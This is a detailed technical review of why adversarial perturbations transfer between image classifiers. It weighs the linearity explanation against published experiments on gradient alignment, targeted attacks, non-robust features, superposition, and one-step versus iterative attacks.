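A network's wrong answers can be spread unevenly across classes. In the appendix to their 2014 work, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a maxout network images of random noise. Of its confident answers, 45.3% were "5" and none were "8". Two unrelated models that answered "5" and "8" at these rates would agree on at least 24% of such images. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 answered "frog" in 49.7% of its confident responses to noise and never gave five of the ten classes.

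A proper baseline would shuffle one model's wrong answers among all the perturbed 4s, count how often the two models still agree, and repeat this for each digit. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report one. The RBF network's agreement rate of about 54% is a rough substitute. If easily confused digits account for that rate, the softmax classifier's extra 30 points of agreement are the best evidence in the test that the networks resemble one linear classifier.

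The test used one dataset, on which linear classifiers perform well, and it transferred perturbations only from the network to the shallow models. When Charles and colleagues tried the reverse on MNIST, perturbations computed on linear SVMs harmed networks only slightly more than noise did.

The linearity explanation assumes that models learn similar weights from different subsets of the training data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regression models trained on different subsets of the MNIST 3s and 7s. Their weights look similar, so their adversarial examples should be similar too. This supports the assumption for linear models on an easy task, but it doesn't show whether networks resemble those models.

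### Gradients of ImageNet networks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, directly compared the loss gradients of five networks trained on ImageNet: VGG-16, GoogLeNet, and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. For 100 photographs that all five classified correctly, they calculated the cosine of the angle between each pair of networks' gradients. The averages ranged from 0.01, between GoogLeNet and each of the ResNets, to 0.04, between the two deepest ResNets. Liu and colleagues called the gradients almost orthogonal and concluded that the 2014 explanation, which Goodfellow and colleagues had tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, does not hold for ImageNet.

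These cosines are low but well above chance. With about 150,000 input values, the cosine between two unrelated gradients typically has a magnitude of about 0.0025, and it averages zero over many images. A cosine of 0.02 is eight times that magnitude. If the networks were linear, a step along the source's gradient would change the target's loss eight times as much as random noise of the same length, and one fiftieth as much as a step along the target's own gradient.

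Weak alignment like this can still be enough for transfer when the perturbation is much larger than the source network requires, and the measured transfer rates fit this pattern. Perturbations that typically changed each pixel by 1.2 to 1.6, on the 0 to 255 scale, fooled the source on every photograph, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the perturbed photographs correctly. When the typical change was about 23, they classified only 5% to 39% correctly. Random noise of that size left accuracy at 67% to 86%. For two equally vulnerable linear models with a cosine of 0.02, a change of 23 would be enough for transfer if the smallest change that fooled the source were below 0.46. Liu and colleagues' smallest perturbations were larger than that, but their search did not try to minimise size.

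The cosines between the networks' gradients are much harder to reconcile with a close resemblance to one linear classifier. If each network's gradient is the sum of a common linear part and an unrelated remainder, and its cosine with the common part is $a$, then the cosine between two networks' gradients is $a^2$. A measured cosine of 0.02 therefore gives an $a$ of about 0.14, and the common part makes up only 2% of each gradient's squared length.

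One could reply that the gradient at a single point is a poor guide to what networks share, because it may contain parts that change quickly and cancel out over a longer step. In support of this, Liu and colleagues moved one photograph along VGG-16's gradient and recorded ResNet-152's answers. The answer became wrong, returned to the correct class twice as the step grew, and then became wrong again. A linear classifier cannot behave like this, because the inputs it assigns to a class form a convex region, which a straight line cannot leave and re-enter. Networks may therefore share more than their gradients at a single point suggest, but if this reply is right, they are not linear over the distance that the perturbation covers.

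The result could also depend on the dataset. The distances that Tramèr and colleagues measured between MNIST networks implied an alignment of about 0.8 under the linear calculation. They also found that different models' decision boundaries are close together in arbitrary directions, not only adversarial ones. Liu and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet. They plotted five networks' predictions around a photograph of an anemone fish, in a plane containing VGG-16's gradient and a random direction, and the boundaries of the networks' correct regions lined up well. Only VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong predictions inside its region, and a perturbation that ended there would fool only that network. The hole is an example of the pockets that researchers had proposed before 2014, although most of the transfer evidently had another cause.

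Farther from the photograph, the plots don't fit the claim that the networks resemble one linear classifier. Far enough along any direction, a linear classifier predicts the class whose score grows fastest in that direction, so models that resembled the same one should agree at long distances. Along VGG-16's gradient, the predictions of all three ResNets first changed to "orange", but farther out they differed from each other.

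### Agreement on the wrong class

Targeted attacks, which push an image towards a wrong class the attacker has chosen, also test the claim. If networks shared the weights of one linear classifier, a perturbation that raised the chosen class's score in one network would raise it in the others. Liu and colleagues chose a class unlike the true one for each photograph and used optimisation to compute the perturbation on one network. That network assigned the chosen class to every photograph, but the other networks did so for only 0% to 4% of them.

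This rules out a close resemblance but not a weak one. An ordinary attack succeeds if any of 999 wrong classes overtakes the correct one, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the chosen class beats all the others. A weakly aligned perturbation could therefore often succeed as an ordinary attack but rarely as a targeted one. Some directions do push many networks towards the same chosen class. When Liu and colleagues attacked four networks at once with somewhat larger perturbations, the fifth network gave the chosen class for 11% to 46% of the photographs.

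With ordinary attacks on VGG-16, when two networks both misclassified a photograph, they gave the same wrong class between 13% and 40% of the time. Some of this agreement occurs because the networks give certain classes often. VGG-16 labelled 15% of the perturbed photographs a jigsaw puzzle, and GoogLeNet 7%. But the published frequencies of the most common answers imply that these two networks would agree by chance on less than 5% of photographs, and they agreed on 17%. The true rate of chance agreement is probably higher than this estimate, which ignores that some photographs have an obvious second-best label, such as a similar breed of dog.

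Random target classes largely solve the problem of easily confused classes. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues used both random targets and ordinary attacks in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) to distinguish two outcomes when both models are fooled. The target model makes the "same mistake" if it gives the source model's wrong class, and a "different mistake" if it gives another wrong class. They counted only images that both models had classified correctly and whose perturbed versions fooled the source model.

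One experiment altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to make a ResNet-18 classify each as a randomly chosen wrong class, then tested the images on VGG-16. The attack fooled the ResNet-18 on 4,586 images. VGG-16 made the same mistake on 426 of these, made a different mistake on 250, and classified the rest correctly, so 63% of its mistakes matched. If its mistakes were unrelated to the random targets, about one in nine would match, even if some classes are easier to confuse than others. These two networks therefore share something specific to each class.

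Most mistakes were also the same with the other networks and attacks that Waseda and colleagues tested, and same mistakes were most frequent between similar models. But some different mistakes occurred in every test. On STL-10, another ten-class photograph dataset, a one-step targeted attack produced different mistakes on about 20% of the images that fooled the source network, even when the two networks had the same architecture and initial weights. Different mistakes also occurred between a network and an earlier version of itself from the same training run. Larger perturbations produced more same mistakes without reducing the share of different ones.

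Another experiment by Waseda and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks resemble one linear classifier. For each image, they searched for a single perturbation that would make two networks assign it to two different, randomly chosen classes. The search succeeded on more than 90% of images from CIFAR-10 and STL-10. For CIFAR-10, the perturbation had a 2-norm of at most 1, which typically changes each pixel by less than 5 on the 0 to 255 scale. The pairs included two ResNet-18s that started from the same weights and differed only through chance events in training, such as the order of the images. Identical linear classifiers would always classify the same image the same way, and nearly identical ones would disagree only close to a boundary or after a large perturbation. These networks therefore differ substantially in some directions that an attacker can easily find,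 even if they agree in others.

### Networks that learn a linear classifier first

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, found evidence that seems more favourable to the 2014 claim. They asked how much of a network's performance a linear classifier can explain at each stage of training. Let $Y$ be the true labels, $F$ the network's answers and $L$ the linear classifier's answers. The mutual information $I(F;Y)$ measures, in bits, how much the network's answers reveal about the labels. $I(F;Y|L)$ measures how much they add for someone who already knows the linear classifier's answers. The part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains is

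$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y|L)$$

They trained networks on four tasks with two classes each. When each network first matched the linear classifier's accuracy, they divided $\mu_Y(F;L)$ by $I(F;Y)$. For comparison, they computed the same ratio for an artificial classifier that was equally accurate but made its mistakes at random.

| Task | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Share explained by the linear classifier | Share explained by the artificial classifier |
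|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic data with a sine wave | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The table uses the values from the paper's appendix. For the split into the first and last five classes, the main text instead gives 0.80 and 0.31. However, a classifier with 58% accuracy and random mistakes would explain only about 2% of the performance of an equally accurate network, which matches the appendix.

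Early in training, a linear classifier explained most of these networks' performance in predicting the labels. As training continued, the part it explained, $\mu_Y(F;L)$, stayed near the linear classifier's own performance, even after the network had fitted every training image. This suggests that the networks retained what the linear classifier captures while learning more.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement only on ordinary test images, not adversarial ones, so their result suggests a possible mechanism for the shared linear classifier claim but doesn't test it on adversarial examples. They stress that a network's boundary may be very complex even when a linear classifier predicts most of its answers. In one small example, the data lay almost along a line, and a linear rule determined the labels except for 10% that were wrong. After a few hundred training steps, the network's boundary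 was strongly nonlinear away from the data. As in the tilting account, agreement on ordinary images reveals little about a network's gradient in directions where the data hardly vary.

The linear classifier may also differ between networks. Many linear classifiers perform about equally well at separating the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. Nakkiran and colleagues note that the one a network learns first could depend on its initial weights, so they had to search for the linear classifier that best matched each network. This weakens the assumption that one stable linear classifier underlies all the networks, at least on a task where no linear classifier is very accurate.

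On that task, the linear classifier also explains little of a fully trained network's performance. If the two classes are equally common and have equal error rates, the linear classifier's 58% accuracy corresponds to about 0.02 bits of information about the label. An 18-layer ResNet exceeded 90% accuracy, which corresponds to more than about 0.53 bits, so the linear classifier could explain at most 4% of its performance. On the MNIST task, the linear classifier provides about 0.44 bits out of a possible 1. Networks may therefore resemble a linear classifier substantially on digits but only slightly on photographs.

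Nakkiran and colleagues also compared this ResNet with shallow convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. As training progressed, the two-layer network was the first to stop accounting for the ResNet's further improvement, followed by the four-layer and then the six-layer network, though the stages overlapped. If independently trained networks learn the same functions in the same order, they would share nonlinear functions as well as linear ones.

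### Shared features that need not be linear

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples come from non-robust features. These are patterns in the data that predict the label well, but people cannot interpret them and small perturbations can change them. On this account, perturbations transfer because networks trained on the same task learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that adds a pattern typical of dogs pushes all of the networks towards "dog". The pattern can be any function of the pixels, so neither the pattern nor the network needs to be linear.

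Waseda and colleagues tested this account with a method from Ilyas and colleagues. The experimenter perturbs every training image towards a random class and relabels it with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person, because only the perturbation is related to them. If a new network trained on these images can classify ordinary test images, the perturbations must contain patterns that predict the true classes.

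Waseda and colleagues perturbed images to push two networks towards different, randomly chosen classes. They made two training sets from these images, one labelled with the first network's class and the other with the second's, and trained new networks on each. When they attacked two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the new networks correctly classified between 50% and 59% of ordinary test images, compared with 10% for guessing. A single perturbation can therefore contain useful patterns for two classes. Waseda and colleagues conclude that networks make different mistakes when they rely on these patterns to different degrees.

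The result was less clear when Waseda and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. A new VGG-16 trained on the original VGG-16's classes reached 71.0% accuracy, but a new ResNet-18 trained on the same images and labels reached only 10.2%. They count 10.2% as better than guessing, but the difference is negligible. Either the new ResNet-18 could not use the patterns that fooled the original VGG-16, which would fit their explanation, or its training failed.

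These accuracies also suggest that the patterns are not all linear. A linear classifier on raw CIFAR-10 pixels typically reaches about 40%, well below what most of the new networks achieved. If the perturbations contained only the weights of a shared linear classifier, networks that learned from them would be unlikely to do so much better.

Non-robust features probably do not explain every adversarial example. Waseda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Preetum Nakkiran produced adversarial examples that fooled one network but not another with the same architecture and training data. Nakkiran argued that some perturbations exploit directions unrelated to the true distribution of the data. Such perturbations would not transfer and would resemble those in Tanay and Griffin's account of overfitting. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) accepts that non-robust features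 exist but argues that they depend on the same patterns as robust ones. If so, non-robust features may be less alien to people than they seem.

### Superposition and internal representations

The shared-features account does not explain why small perturbations can change useful features so easily. Work from 2025 suggests superposition as the cause, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different features must then overlap, so changing one feature affects others. This interference is small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can combine many small interferences.

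*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends this to transfer. Correlations in the data influence which features overlap, so models trained on the same data arrange their features similarly and have similar weaknesses. In small artificial models, accuracy under attack fell steadily as more features shared the same number of dimensions. Without superposition, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation size produced no adversarial examples, because changing the answer required turning the input into a real member of the other class. Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images were hard to attack for the same reason.

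The superposition explanation is compatible with linearity. The best perturbation from class $j$ to class $k$ in these models is proportional to $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$, where $W_e$ maps the input to the internal representation and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the class vectors. This expression is also the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in a linear classifier that applies $W_e$ and then takes the dot product with each class vector. Superposition could therefore explain why separately trained linear models have similar weights and why nonlinear ones have similar features.

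The evidence from real networks is more limited. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that in toy models, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other. In a ResNet-18, only the effect of robustness on superposition could be tested, because no method exists for controlling superposition in real networks. Superposition may therefore be connected to robustness in real networks without causing their vulnerability.

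*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes between networks responding similarly to inputs and having similar internal representations. It considers two networks that compute exactly the same function but represent the input differently. For example, suppose one layer of the second network outputs a rotated version $Qh$ of the first network's vector $h$, and the next layer reverses the rotation. Any perturbation of the input then has the same effect on both networks. But a perturbation $\delta$ that an attacker adds to $h$ in the first network has a different effect when added to $Qh$ in the second, because this is equivalent to adding $Q^{-1}\delta$ to $h$. If the rotation is random, $Q^{-1}\delta$ points in a random direction.

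The argument does not assume that the networks are linear. Input perturbations would transfer perfectly between two identical copies of a highly nonlinear function. Successful transfer is therefore evidence that networks respond to images in similar ways, but it cannot show that they respond like a linear classifier.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

A direct test would remove the linear part of a perturbation. An experimenter could train a linear classifier on the same data as the networks, subtract the part of each perturbation that changes this classifier's relative scores, and rescale the rest to the original size. If the perturbation then did no better than noise against the target, that would strongly support the claim that the networks resemble one linear classifier. If it still transferred, the networks would have to share something else. CIFAR-10 has ten classes,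 so the subtraction would remove at most nine of an image's 3,072 dimensions and leave most nonlinear features nearly untouched.

Training a linear classifier on the images from the relabelling experiment could also separate the accounts. If the shared linear classifier claim is correct, this classifier should label ordinary test images about as well as a linear classifier trained in the usual way. If only networks could learn from the perturbations, the shared patterns would have to be nonlinear. Waseda and colleagues trained only networks on their relabelled images.

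A third possibility is a task that no linear classifier can solve. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits so that the product of two centre pixels helps identify the digit, a feature no linear classifier can use. The same change to either pixel would fool two quadratic models that both relied on this product, and a linear classifier would not help predict this. Shared nonlinear features can therefore cause transfer in principle, but how much of the transfer between ordinary image classifiers they cause is still an empirical question.

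## Comparisons of one-step and iterative attacks

On a linear model, an iterative attack gains nothing over a one-step attack by recomputing the gradient at each step. Evidence about linearity therefore comes from how much the two attacks differ on real networks and which transfers better.

### Equal endpoints on a linear model

Suppose that a two-class linear model gives an input the score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and that the correct class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Its cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-y\,s(x)})$, and the loss gradient is

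$$\nabla_x J = -\frac{y}{1+e^{\,y\,s(x)}}\;w$$

The fraction changes in size along the path but never in sign, so every step of the iterative attack moves input value $i$ by $\alpha$ in the direction $-y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. After $N$ steps the value has moved by $N\alpha$, or by $\epsilon$ if clipping stopped it. If $N\alpha$ is at least $\epsilon$, the attack ends at $x - y\,\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the same point the one-step attack reaches.

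Identical perturbations have the same effect on any target, even a highly nonlinear one. So if one-step and iterative attacks transfer differently, the source is not a two-class linear model, but the target may or may not be linear.

The endpoints of the two attacks depend on the gradient's direction, not its length, so the large gradient changes that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured may not move the endpoints apart. Small changes in direction also make little difference. If the gradient's elements are normally distributed and each changes by an independent random amount that is typically $c$ times as large, the share of signs that flip is $\arctan(c)/\pi$, which is 3% for $c = 0.1$ and 25% for $c = 1$. The flips occur mostly where the gradient is small.

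With more than two classes, the endpoints can differ even if every score is exactly linear. The loss gradient is then

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(w_k - w_y)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, and these probabilities change along the path. Suppose that raising one pixel raises the score of class B by 1 relative to the correct class and lowers that of class C by 2. If B has a probability of 3% and C of 1%, the gradient for this pixel is $0.03 - 0.02 = 0.01$, so both attacks begin by raising it. If changes to other pixels then bring the probabilities to 20% and 30%, the gradient becomes $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$ and the iterative attack starts lowering the pixel. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, some of the difference between the attacks may come from softmax and not from the network.

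### Four Inception networks

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues independently trained four ImageNet networks. Two were copies of Inception v3 that differed in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. The third was an Inception v3 with ELUs, a smoother alternative to ReLUs, and the fourth was an Inception v4. They used each network to perturb 1,000 random test photographs, with an epsilon of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and tested the perturbed photographs on the other three.

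The comparison also included a second iterative attack, which raises the probability of the class the source model rates least likely. A two-class linear model has only one other class, so all three attacks would end at the same point. On the Inception networks, the three attacks gave very different results.

| | One-step | Iterative | Iterative, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source wrong (one Inception v3) | 65% | 78% | 100% |
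| Transfer rate to the other Inception v3 | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Raw error rate of the other Inception v3 | 52% | 51% | 32% |
| Transfer rate, average of all 12 pairs | 54% | 39% | 12% |
| Raw error rate, average of all 12 pairs | 51% | 46% | 31% |

Much of the gap between the two measures comes from the 22% of photographs that Inception v3 misclassifies without any attack. Assuming it still misclassifies them under attack, the one-step attack newly fooled the source on about 43% of the photographs, and 56% of these, or 24% of the total, also fooled the target. The iterative attack newly fooled the source on about 56% of the photographs, and 26% of the total also fooled the target. It fooled both networks slightly more often than the one-step attack, but its transfer rate was lower because it also fooled the source on more photographs that did not fool the target.

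For the attack on the least likely class, the same calculation gives 10% of the photographs. The measured raw error rate is 32%, but this includes the 22% of existing errors, so about two thirds of it is unrelated to transfer.

The one-step attack also had the higher raw error rate in all 12 pairs, by between 1 and 10 percentage points, so its advantage is not just a result of how the transfer rate is defined. Kurakin and colleagues also used a stricter count, in which an error meant that the correct class was not among the target's five highest scores. Between the two copies of Inception v3, this error rate was 28% for the one-step attack and 17% for the iterative attack, compared with about 6% for unmodified photographs. The two attacks moved the correct class out of first place about equally often, but the one-step attack pushed it further down.

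The results on the source model are evidence against the local linearity claim. On a two-class linear model, no perturbation within epsilon can be more effective than the one-step attack, yet on the source model that attack left about a third of the photographs correctly classified while another attack left almost none. Softmax could account for some of that gap, but it does not easily explain the effect of epsilon. When Kurakin and colleagues took one step towards the least likely class, accuracy rose from 27.2% to 29.5% as epsilon increased from 8 to 16. In a linear classifier with any number of classes, a larger step in the same direction cannot return an image to the correct class once a smaller step has moved it out. The rise could come from photographs that the network originally misclassified, but more likely some perturbed photographs re-entered the correct region.

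One-step adversarial training produced a much larger gap between the two attacks. A network trained on one-step examples classified 73.9% of photographs correctly under a one-step attack at an epsilon of 16, but only 1.5% under the iterative version of the same attack. Its gradient at the original image was almost useless for predicting the loss 16 units away.

Kurakin and colleagues noticed that the attacks that fooled the source most often were the least likely to transfer. They suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source's particular parameters, but did not investigate this. They also found that the transfer rate rose with epsilon for every attack. When epsilon increased from 8 to 16, the number of photographs that fooled the source grew by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target grew by more than 20%. This fits the broad directions claim, since a perturbation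 that has crossed the source's boundary can also cross the target's if it goes further in roughly the right direction.

### More steps and longer perturbations

In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) used a ResNet-50 to perturb 1,000 photographs from a 2017 attack competition, at an epsilon of 16/255, and tested them on several other networks. At a fixed step size, transfer improved with more steps and then levelled off. With enough steps, the iterative attack transferred better than the one-step attack. If iterative attacks overfit, transfer should eventually have got worse as the number of steps grew.

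They trace part of the earlier result to the length of the perturbation. The one-step attack moves every pixel by the full epsilon, which gives the largest 2-norm that the limit allows. Researchers commonly give the iterative attack just enough steps to reach that limit, such as 16 steps of size 1 for an epsilon of 16. A pixel then moves the full 16 only if its gradient never changes sign. If the sign is positive for 12 steps and negative for 4, the pixel moves only 8. If the signs are random, the typical distance is 4. The iterative attack therefore tests a smaller perturbation at the same nominal epsilon. On a linear target, halving the length of a perturbation without changing its direction halves its effect.

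Zhang, Benz and colleagues varied the step size and the number of steps, and found that transfer closely tracked the perturbation's length, measured by the 2-norm. They point out that length cannot be the whole explanation, because the one-step attack's perturbation already has the greatest possible length and the iterative attack still surpassed it in transfer. The iterative attack must therefore have found a better direction.

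They also recorded how far the correct class fell in the ranking of all 1,000 classes. Perturbations that pushed it further down in the source model tended to push it further down in the target. After 20 steps of size 1/255, its average rank in the target was only around 15, and larger steps brought it to around 40. Transfer to the target thus increased with strength against the source, which contradicts the inverse relationship that Kurakin and colleagues suspected, at least for this family of attacks. The iterative attack used by Kurakin and colleagues took 20 small steps, so it may have stopped well before its transfer levelled off.

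### Results at several perturbation sizes

The number of steps explains only some of the one-step attack's wins. Guo, Li and Chen (2020), in *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, ran both attacks as baselines for a method that treats the source as more linear when computing its gradient. They used 100 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 300 on ImageNet, enough that more steps no longer helped. From each dataset, they chose 5,000 images that all the targets classified correctly, so the success rates exclude the targets' existing errors. The source was a VGG-19 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with five targets each. Epsilon is on a scale from 0 to 1.

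| Dataset | Epsilon | One-step, average success | Iterative, average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 35.6% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 55.1% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 78.2% | 84.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.03 | 26.2% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 36.1% | 38.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 56.0% | 63.1% |

On CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.03, the iterative attack fooled a wide ResNet on 64.3% of the images and the one-step attack on 39.5%. The iterative attack also had the higher transfer rate when counting only images that fooled the source model. It fooled the source on practically every image, so its transfer rate was about 64%. The one-step attack fooled the source on 66.7% of the images, so its transfer rate was at most 59%, even if every image that fooled the wide ResNet also fooled the source.

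On ImageNet at the same epsilon, the one-step attack did better on all five targets, even though the iterative attack ran for 300 iterations. At epsilons of 0.05 and 0.1, the iterative attack did better on four of the five. Zhang, Benz and colleagues used an epsilon of about 0.06, within the range where Guo and colleagues also found that the iterative attack did better on average. Which attack transfers better therefore depends on the dataset, the target and epsilon as well as the number of steps.

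The overfitting conjecture may still be partly right. When Guo and colleagues added randomness at each iteration, the iterative attack's average success rate on ImageNet rose from 38.6% to 50.0% at an epsilon of 0.05 and from 22.2% to 29.8% at 0.03, which put it ahead of the one-step attack at 0.03 too. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger gain from averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image at each step. Between a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-201, the success rate rose from 65.4% to 90.0% at an epsilon of 16/255. If noise helps this much, the plain iterative attack must be following details of the source's gradient that vary over short distances and that other networks do not share.

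This suggests two ways in which an iterative attack could find a better direction than a one-step attack. The networks may curve in similar ways, so following the source's curvature also helps against the target. Or the gradient may have a local part that other networks don't share and that largely cancels when the attack adds up many gradients, as in the possible reply to Liu and colleagues' low cosines. If the local part is three times as large as the shared part, a single gradient has a cosine of 0.32 with the shared part, and the average of 16 gradients with independent local parts has a cosine of 0.80.

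The second possibility fits the 2014 explanation much better, because the part the networks share could be close to linear. An experimenter could distinguish the two possibilities by averaging the source's gradient over random points near the original image and taking one step along the signs of that average. If this step transferred as well as the iterative attack, cancellation would be enough to explain the improvement. If it transferred much worse, the path itself would matter, and the networks would probably share some of their curvature.

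### Interactions between pixels

Wang and colleagues proposed a more specific account of overfitting, based on how the parts of a perturbation work together. Let $v(S)$ measure how far the attack succeeds when it changes only the pixels in a set $S$. The interaction between pixels $a$ and $b$ is the average, over sets $S$ of the other pixels, of

$$\big[v(S \cup \{a,b\}) - v(S \cup \{a\})\big] - \big[v(S \cup \{b\}) - v(S)\big]$$

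The interaction is the extra effect that pixel $b$ has when the attack also changes pixel $a$. The averaging comes from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. If each pixel alone adds 1 to $v$ and both together add 3, the interaction is 1. If $v$ is linear, both together add 2 and the interaction is zero.

Wang and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that perturbations from many small steps have larger average interactions than perturbations from one step. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains this difference using the Hessian $H$, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes as the input moves, so the gradient at $x + \delta$ is approximately $g + H\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient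 at $x$.

An attack that follows the gradient continuously for a time $\beta$ therefore obeys $d\delta/dt = g + H\delta$. Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, where the gradient has the component $\gamma$, the solution is

$$\delta_{\text{multi}} = \frac{e^{\beta\lambda} - 1}{\lambda}\,\gamma \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \delta_{\text{single}} = \beta\,\gamma$$

for a single step of the same total size. When $\lambda$ is zero, the two are equal. With $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, the multi-step attack moves 3.2 times as far as the single step. It thus concentrates on the directions in which the loss curves upwards most, the top eigenvectors. The sum of all the interactions is approximately $\delta^\top H \delta$, which is largest for perturbations along these same directions.

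If the loss is linear, the Hessian is zero, so the interactions vanish and the attacks coincide. But a linear classifier still has a curved loss. For two classes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the Hessian is $p(1-p)\,ww^\top$, whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue lies along $w$. The gradient also lies along $w$, so emphasising that direction doesn't change the perturbation's direction, which agrees with the equal endpoints derived above. With more classes, the top eigenvectors point along differences between the weight vectors of the likeliest classes. A multi-step attack on a linear network can then push the input towards one wrong class more than the others, as in the example with classes B and C.

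Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain poor transfer in much the same way. Suppose the source model's second most likely class for a photograph of a cat is "dog". An attack with large interactions pushes the image strongly towards "dog", which is less useful against a target model whose second most likely class is "horse". An attack that spreads its effect over several similar classes should transfer better. This may also help explain why the attack on the least likely class transferred so badly between the Inception networks, since that class probably scores low in both.

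The proofs about the twelve methods assume that a perturbation barely changes which units in the network are active. A ReLU network is then almost linear along the perturbation, and nearly all the curvature comes from softmax and cross-entropy. The theory can therefore explain a difference between the attacks without appreciable nonlinearity in the network. It also leaves out the sign and clipping operations that both attacks use in practice, which determine the perturbation's length.

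The experiments are more informative about networks, because Wang and colleagues defined $v$ by the scores before softmax. They varied the attack's settings on two ResNets and two DenseNets while holding the 2-norm fixed, and found that perturbations with larger interactions transferred less well. They then penalised interactions during a 100-step attack on ImageNet at an epsilon of 16/255. The success rate of transfer between a DenseNet-201 and an Inception v4 rose from 37.6% to 63.0%, and the rate for most pairs of networks rose by more than 10 points.

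The penalty favours perturbations whose parts have effects on the source that add up, as they would in a linear model. These perturbations transfer better, which suggests that networks share the additive part of their response more than the rest. This is a weaker version of the shared linear classifier claim. The evidence is coarse because Wang and colleagues, to save computation, divided each image into a 16 by 16 grid and penalised interactions only between the squares. The response within a square could still be strongly nonlinear. They also found that minimising interactions alone, with no term for misclassification, produced perturbations that fooled other networks more often than noise did. The penalty may therefore help fool other networks directly, as well as by reducing overfitting.

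Both papers take it as established that multi-step attacks transfer less well than one-step attacks, citing a 2019 study by Xie and colleagues. The results of Zhang, Benz and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues show that this is true only in some settings. The measured correlation between interactions and transfer does not depend on that premise, but the account does not by itself explain why multi-step attacks often transfer better.

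### Perturbations built not to transfer

An attacker can also remove transfer deliberately. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with the help of ten more ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting weights. Each step moves the image in the direction

$$-\Big(\nabla_x L(f, x, y_{\text{targ}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[\nabla_x L(f_i, x, y)\big]\Big)$$

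where $L$ is the loss, $f$ is the attacked network, $f_i$ are the ten others, $y$ is the correct class and $y_{\text{targ}}$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The first term makes $f$ more likely to give the wrong class, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct one. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not among the ten.

| Attack | Attacked network gives the chosen class | New network gives the chosen class |
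|---|---|---|
| Ordinary iterative, max norm 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Constructed, max norm 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary iterative, 2-norm 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Constructed, 2-norm 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The constructed perturbations had the same size limit as those from the ordinary iterative attack and fooled the attacked network almost as often, but they almost never transferred. Transfer therefore depends on the direction the attacker chooses, not just on fooling one network with a perturbation of a given size. The ordinary attack happens to choose directions that also fool other networks.

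Nakkiran's construction also works on linear classifiers that closely resemble each other, so it does not refute the shared linear classifier claim. Suppose the weight vectors of two linear models have a cosine of $r$. A perturbation along the part of the source's weights that is perpendicular to the target's leaves the target's score unchanged, and changes the source's score $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times as much as the best perturbation of the same 2-norm. If the attacker may use five times the smallest length that fools the source, this perturbation fools the source for any $r$ up to 0.98. Like the experiment in which Waseda and colleagues pushed two networks towards different classes, Nakkiran's result rules out near-copies of one linear classifier, but not networks that share a large linear part.

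Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, using the version in which each image's new label is the next class in the list. A network trained on ordinary perturbations classified 23.7% of normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A network trained on the constructed perturbations classified 2.5% correctly and assigned 75.9% to the next class in the list. It had evidently learned from the images' visible content and learned nothing useful from the perturbations. In a reply published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that the result strengthened the link between such features and transfer.

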